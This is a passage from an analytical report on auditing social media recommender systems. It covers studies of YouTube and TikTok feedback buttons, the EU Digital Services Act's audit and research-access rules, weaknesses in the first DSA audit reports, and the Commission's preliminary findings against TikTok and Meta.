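Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and may have watched videos similar to the ones they rejected, while the automated accounts concentrated on one subject and sent no conflicting signals. Both results could therefore be right, because the button may work well for someone who uses it persistently but do little for someone who presses it occasionally. Mozilla's study also measured whether recommendations were similar to a rejected video, while the study with automated accounts measured whether they belonged to a broad subject. "Don't recommend channel" nearly always removed the channel, but the automated accounts kept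 getting the same subject from other channels.

The second study is much smaller, with about 20 accounts for each action and ten homepage recommendations recorded per account at each stage. It found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. But the accounts always opened a video on the unwanted subject to check those recommendations, so it isn't surprising that YouTube suggested more videos on that subject.

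### Testing TikTok's controls with cloned accounts

To compare controls fairly, an auditor needs accounts with the same history. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy an account's history on TikTok. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while an account watched videos, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a check with cooking videos, four copies got about as many of these videos in their feeds as the original account did, and far more than accounts with no history did.

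They then gave the copies different instructions. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. In 15 larger runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. The accounts that used "Not Interested" watched each video before rejecting it, which may have weakened the signal, so a user who pressed the button at once might get a better result.

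After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the subject and started watching videos on it again. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" if these accounts then got significantly more videos on the subject than accounts that kept rejecting it.

| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

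A relapse isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who rejects cooking videos in January and watches them in June may have changed her mind, and a system that ignored this would have low reachability. But the same responsiveness could harm someone trying to stop gambling. If a rejected subject returned faster than it first appears for a new user, that would suggest TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, but the experiment didn't compare the two speeds.

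Automated accounts can also give false results if the platform doesn't respond to their clicks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and got significantly different results. When the researchers examined the data TikTok held on their accounts, they found signs that the recommender may not have used explicit actions in some tests. An auditor who finds that a button does nothing should therefore request the account's data and check whether the platform registered the clicks.

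### Controls that people don't use

Controls over recommendations help only the users who know about them. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to match YouTube's users by age and sex. About 44 per cent didn't know about the "Not interested" button, and 65 per cent didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Of those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 per cent had used it. If people who receive unwanted recommendations are as likely as other users to know about the button, only about 46 per cent of them have used it. On TikTok, users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu to find the equivalent.

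A law or company policy could require a more prominent button, but auditors would still have to measure whether people used it. Mozilla's experiment was well designed for this because one group did not get the extra button. The researchers could compare how often people gave feedback with one click and with YouTube's own controls, which took at least two.

People also need to see whether a control has worked. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed. More elaborate controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people's experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the results. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues showed 19 people a mock-up with sliders for different kinds of personal data and a diary of how their actions had changed their recommendations.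 The participants said these features helped them understand their influence on the system. Because the study used only a mock-up, it can't show whether people would keep adjusting the sliders over time.

That kind of persistence may matter more than the number of controls. To clear her feed, the woman who watches weight-loss videos late at night would have to find the right button, press it on video after video, and stop watching them in between, which she already finds difficult. An auditor should therefore test controls with people who have tried and failed to change their feeds, and check the feeds again several months later.

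## Requiring audits by law and judging their quality

Outside researchers usually study recommenders through volunteers, automated accounts or access that companies choose to give. A law can give auditors more access, and the European Union adopted such a law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in 2022. Someone could support compulsory audits and still think the ones done under the DSA have been poor.

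### The argument for compulsory audits

The argument for requiring audits by law starts from four claims: users can't see the feed they would otherwise have had, platforms control the data and profit from engagement, recommenders change often, and some of their effects may remain after they change. If these are true, outsiders can't check a recommender properly without the company's help, and the company has reasons not to help.

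Someone whose feed fills with weight-loss videos can't tell how much the ranking contributed, because she doesn't know what a different ranking would have shown her. According to an internal review described in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok used about 10 per cent of its users as a control group and withheld from them design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Those users presumably didn't know this. A dissatisfied user can switch feeds or leave, but only if she notices a problem and blames the feed for it. Even then, leaving won't tell her how the old feed affected her.

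Only TikTok could compare its control group with everyone else. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms have let only a few selected academics run their own experiments. A financial interest in engagement doesn't prove that a company hides harm. Twitter, for example, voluntarily published its own study of political amplification.

Companies object that auditors would expose trade secrets. This is a good reason to keep source code and ranking weights confidential, but auditors can run many useful tests without either. A European Commission official told journalists that the Commission's investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" to test TikTok.

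Privacy is a more serious concern, because a record of who lingered on videos about self-harm is extremely sensitive. But an auditor rarely needs names. The platform could run the auditor's analysis on its own computers and release only averages for large groups. This would make the audit less independent, because the auditor would have to trust the platform to use the right data. As a partial check, the auditor could create automated accounts with known histories and see whether the platform's records of them are correct.

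Because recommenders change often, one good audit reveals little about the system a year later. Meta changed its ranking during its own 2020 election study. Repeating audits makes them more expensive, but the DSA requires them only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Meta's turnover in 2025 was roughly $201 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. If a yearly audit cost $20 million, Meta would spend about 0.01 per cent of its turnover on it. The same bill would bankrupt a small forum, but the threshold exempts forums of that size.

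The claim that effects can outlast the system is the least certain of the four. It depends heavily on the X experiment, in which turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in views that turning it on had produced in other users. If such effects last, correcting a harmful ranking after years of research would be too late for many users.

A recommender system can seriously harm a few people even when its average effect is small. The best experiments, which have found small average effects on political attitudes, or none, therefore don't rule out such harm. Suppose a feed worsens body image by a full standard deviation for one user in 200 and doesn't affect anyone else. On a platform with 100 million users, it would harm 500,000 people. But the average effect would be only 0.005 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 630,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance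 of detecting it.

A more focused audit could find this harm with far fewer participants. If all the affected users were among the 5 per cent who search for diets, one in ten of those searchers would be affected, and the average effect across all the searchers would be 0.1 standard deviations. The audit would then need only about 1,570 of them in each comparison group. Outsiders would struggle to find such people, but the platform could do so in minutes. The sceptics' evidence is still a reason not to presume what audits will find. If good audits found no harm for several years, legislators could reasonably require them less often.

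An audit requires a company to reveal what its ranking does, which interferes with speech much less than an order to change the ranking. For example, an order to recommend fewer videos about sadness would reduce the audience for lawful speech, including videos by people who talk candidly about their own depression. Audits carry some risk too, since a government could investigate only the spread of opinions it dislikes. Publishing each audit's questions and results would make this bias easier to spot.

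The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because the platform can present it as an endorsement. Whether this happens depends on what auditors do.

### What the DSA requires

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

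The option without profiling need not be chronological. A list of the country's most popular videos would seem to qualify, and it could be worse for some users than a personalised feed. An auditor could test whether the option stops profiling by turning it on for accounts in the same place with very different viewing histories. Their feeds should differ no more than those of accounts with identical histories.

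Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including how their recommenders contribute to them, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. The law doesn't list changes in what people want as a risk. An auditor could examine the shift in the voter's priorities towards crime as a possible risk to public debate, but the listener's new taste for jazz would probably fall outside the law.

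Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations and gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform chooses the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result or use the same firm for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

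Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland's. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

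The Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to use them. A simpler procedure covers publicly visible data, such as posts and view counts, but platforms have resisted this too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that researchers' access to data was not working properly at TikTok and other platforms (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

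### What the first published audits tested

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round of DSA audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed a general standard that uses financial auditing methods, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure to see whether it works.

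These methods suit a company's accounts, because an approval process that works today will normally work tomorrow. But a recommender keeps learning, and its engineers keep changing it. Suppose the option to turn off personalisation stops working for 30 consecutive days in a year. An auditor who tests it on one random day has an 8 per cent chance of noticing, while one who tests it every month will almost certainly notice.

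The reports are easiest to compare on Article 27, which all four auditing teams had to check.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported about users' ranking options |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations changed after the auditor changed the options |
| Facebook | EY | The options were available and easy to reach |
| Instagram | EY | The same, in nearly the same words |
| TikTok | KPMG | Not enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |

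EY's published reasoning on Facebook and Instagram shows that users could find the options, but not that the options had any effect. The YouTube test is better because it compared recommendations before and after a change, though EY didn't report how much the recommendations differed.

The Facebook and Instagram reports are almost identical, possibly for innocent reasons. Meta owns both platforms, which may share software, and EY may have used one template. But the platforms have different users and posts, so readers need to know what EY tested on each. The confidential versions may contain this information, but the public can't read them.

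KPMG was more candid about TikTok's recommenders, writing that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made". Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms got positive conclusions based on similarly thin evidence. If this pattern continues, platforms will have a reason to hire auditors who admit less. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish that it will continue, and TikTok may have kept worse records.

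The reports were also weak on the protection of minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's system for telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure. For Meta, it accepted the ages users entered themselves. A platform's explanations for its recommendations can also be unreliable. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

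The Commission's audit rules allow weak evidence. Under the text on Eurlexa, interviews and documents count as audit evidence alongside tests. According to Solarova and colleagues, the rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for any of these. A stricter standard could force auditors to use the same test on very different platforms, but the rules could still require at least one direct test of any feature that a platform presents as a safeguard.

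Solarova and colleagues also warn of "audit capture", where auditors' results are biased because they depend financially on the platforms that pay them. They mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for the Commission's supervision, so it could fund auditors the same way and choose them itself.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

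On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced the preliminary findings of its own investigation into TikTok. The Commission objects in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it.

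In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of permitted videos could harm people (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). But it rated this risk only as part of "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. If dangerous challenges had become rarer while rabbit holes had become worse, the rating might not have changed.

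TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid showing several similar videos in a row. To justify the medium rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people used its tools, but not whether the tools changed their feeds.

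The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. According to Martin, they deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos, which seem harmless on their own. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "Not interested" stopped working after a while.

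The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly (AsiaOne, 2026, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*). TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It said it had a strong record of protecting people and gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they saw.

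Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy is understandable, but it makes errors harder to find. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, found that "Not Interested" worked quite well for cooking videos when cloned accounts kept using it. The Commission may have tested for longer or chosen subjects that are harder to escape. It could publish its definitions and its results for each subject without revealing how it disguised its accounts.

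The evidence described so far also mostly concerns what TikTok showed people. The claim that such videos damage mental health depends on expert judgement and other research. That may be enough under the DSA, which requires platforms to reduce risks before anyone proves harm to a particular person, but it doesn't measure the effect of TikTok's feed on users' mental health.

The proposed remedy needs testing too. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for diet videos, and a feed based on stated preferences would supply them. On Twitter, a feed built from stated preferences had less hostility but also fewer posts from political opponents. TikTok could try the new ranking on a random group of users first and check for such side effects.

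### Addictive design and later decisions

The Commission had already issued preliminary findings on addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, which could put users into "autopilot mode". A Commission spokesman quoted in the Star Tribune also blamed autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission had reviewed TikTok's internal data and the scientific literature and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction, according to a press release reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

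In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc reports that it told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) says the findings also covered personalised recommendations. When a platform combines these features, an auditor can't tell from total use which one is responsible. Meta or TikTok could find out by randomly assigning some users to a version without autoplay, some to one without personalised recommendations, and some to one without either.

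Both companies can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. Ströbele Romero reports that the fines so far have been much smaller, that these cases have no fixed deadlines, and that the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than punish TikTok.

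All three cases still appeared to be preliminary in early December 2026. The Commission secured binding commitments from Meta on 3 December, but they concern reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026).

The same day, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) notes that this risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Reporting a problem every year evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it.

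The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to choose what they recommend to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

### Audit requirements outside the EU

No law outside the EU seems to require a yearly independent audit of how a social media feed affects its users, though several laws partly resemble the DSA. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess risks, including those from their algorithms, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a report from an outside expert, but it doesn't require an outside audit every year. China requires companies to review their own recommendation algorithms regularly. New York City requires yearly independent audits, but only for bias in software that employers use to select candidates for jobs or promotions.

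Lawsuits can also force changes. TikTok recently reached a settlement in Alabama. Commission officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case, though they have an interest in saying so.

### Ways of gaining access

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three difficulties for outside researchers, who can't change a platform's system, observe what it does, or find out how it produces its results. The main ways of gaining access solve different parts of this problem.

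| Access | What researchers can do | Who can prevent it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a platform | Change the feeds of many real users, including on phones | The platform | The company controls the system and may change it during the study |
| Legal request under Article 40 | Obtain internal data, perhaps including results of past experiments | The regulator, or the platform if its objection succeeds | Researchers can't order a new experiment |
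| Browser extension | Record or reorder volunteers' feeds | The platform, by changing its website | Misses phone apps and posts that the platform never sent |
| Open platform | Build a feed and offer it to real users | Usually nobody, as long as the platform stays open | Its users and posts may differ from those of larger platforms |

Bluesky is the best-known open platform. It separates the network's posts and accounts from the software that ranks them, so outsiders can write their own ranking algorithms and offer them to users. Researchers can therefore run an experiment like the one around the 2024 US election without asking the company to change anything. Condom-Tibau and colleagues consider this a new kind of field experiment, though they accept that open platforms give researchers only partial control.

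A partnership is still the only practical way to experiment on hundreds of thousands of Facebook or TikTok users. Researchers could make a partnership more trustworthy by requiring the company to log every change to its ranking and to let them publish without its approval. They could also combine methods. For example, an experiment on Bluesky could show what happens when a feed promotes posts that people view for longer, and a legal request could reveal how much weight TikTok gives to viewing time. The effect might differ on TikTok, but researchers would have a better idea of what to look for.

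### A checklist for judging an audit

The weaknesses in the first DSA audits and in TikTok's risk assessment suggest questions to ask about any audit, including one by a regulator or a university.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What harm did the auditor look for? | One rating for a broad category | A particular harm to a particular group of users |
| What did the auditor compare the feed with? | Nothing, or a target the company set | A comparison chosen before seeing the data |
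| Where did the evidence come from? | Company documents and interviews | The auditor's own tests, or company data that the auditor checked |
| Does the evidence fit the safeguard? | Number of videos removed or people using a tool | How much the safeguard changed users' feeds |
| What did the auditor measure? | Exposure, presented as proof of changed beliefs | Exposure, behaviour, beliefs or preferences, clearly separated |
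| When did the tests take place? | On one day | Repeatedly, with a record of changes to the system |
| How large an effect could the audit have missed? | Only "no evidence of harm" | A range of plausible effects, including for vulnerable users |
| Who controlled the audit? | The platform chose the auditor and could block publication | An independent body chose the auditor, who could publish freely |
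| Can others check the work? | Secret methods and no data | Published methods, and data for approved researchers |
| What happened after the last audit? | The same problem in the next report | A deadline for fixing it and a new test |

Few audits will do well on every question, and some weaknesses matter more than others. The Commission's investigation of TikTok did well on the choice of harm and the source of evidence, but poorly on whether others can check the work. An audit of whether a button works doesn't need to measure beliefs. But if the auditor tested the button only by interviewing the engineers who built it, doing well on the other questions can't make up for that.

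The quality of an audit also depends on how many accounts it tests. Suppose the "Not interested" button fails for 1 per cent of users. An auditor who tries it on 25 randomly chosen accounts has a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, while testing 300 accounts would raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the failures mostly affect people who have watched hundreds of videos about dieting, the auditor should test accounts with that history, because a random sample might not include any.
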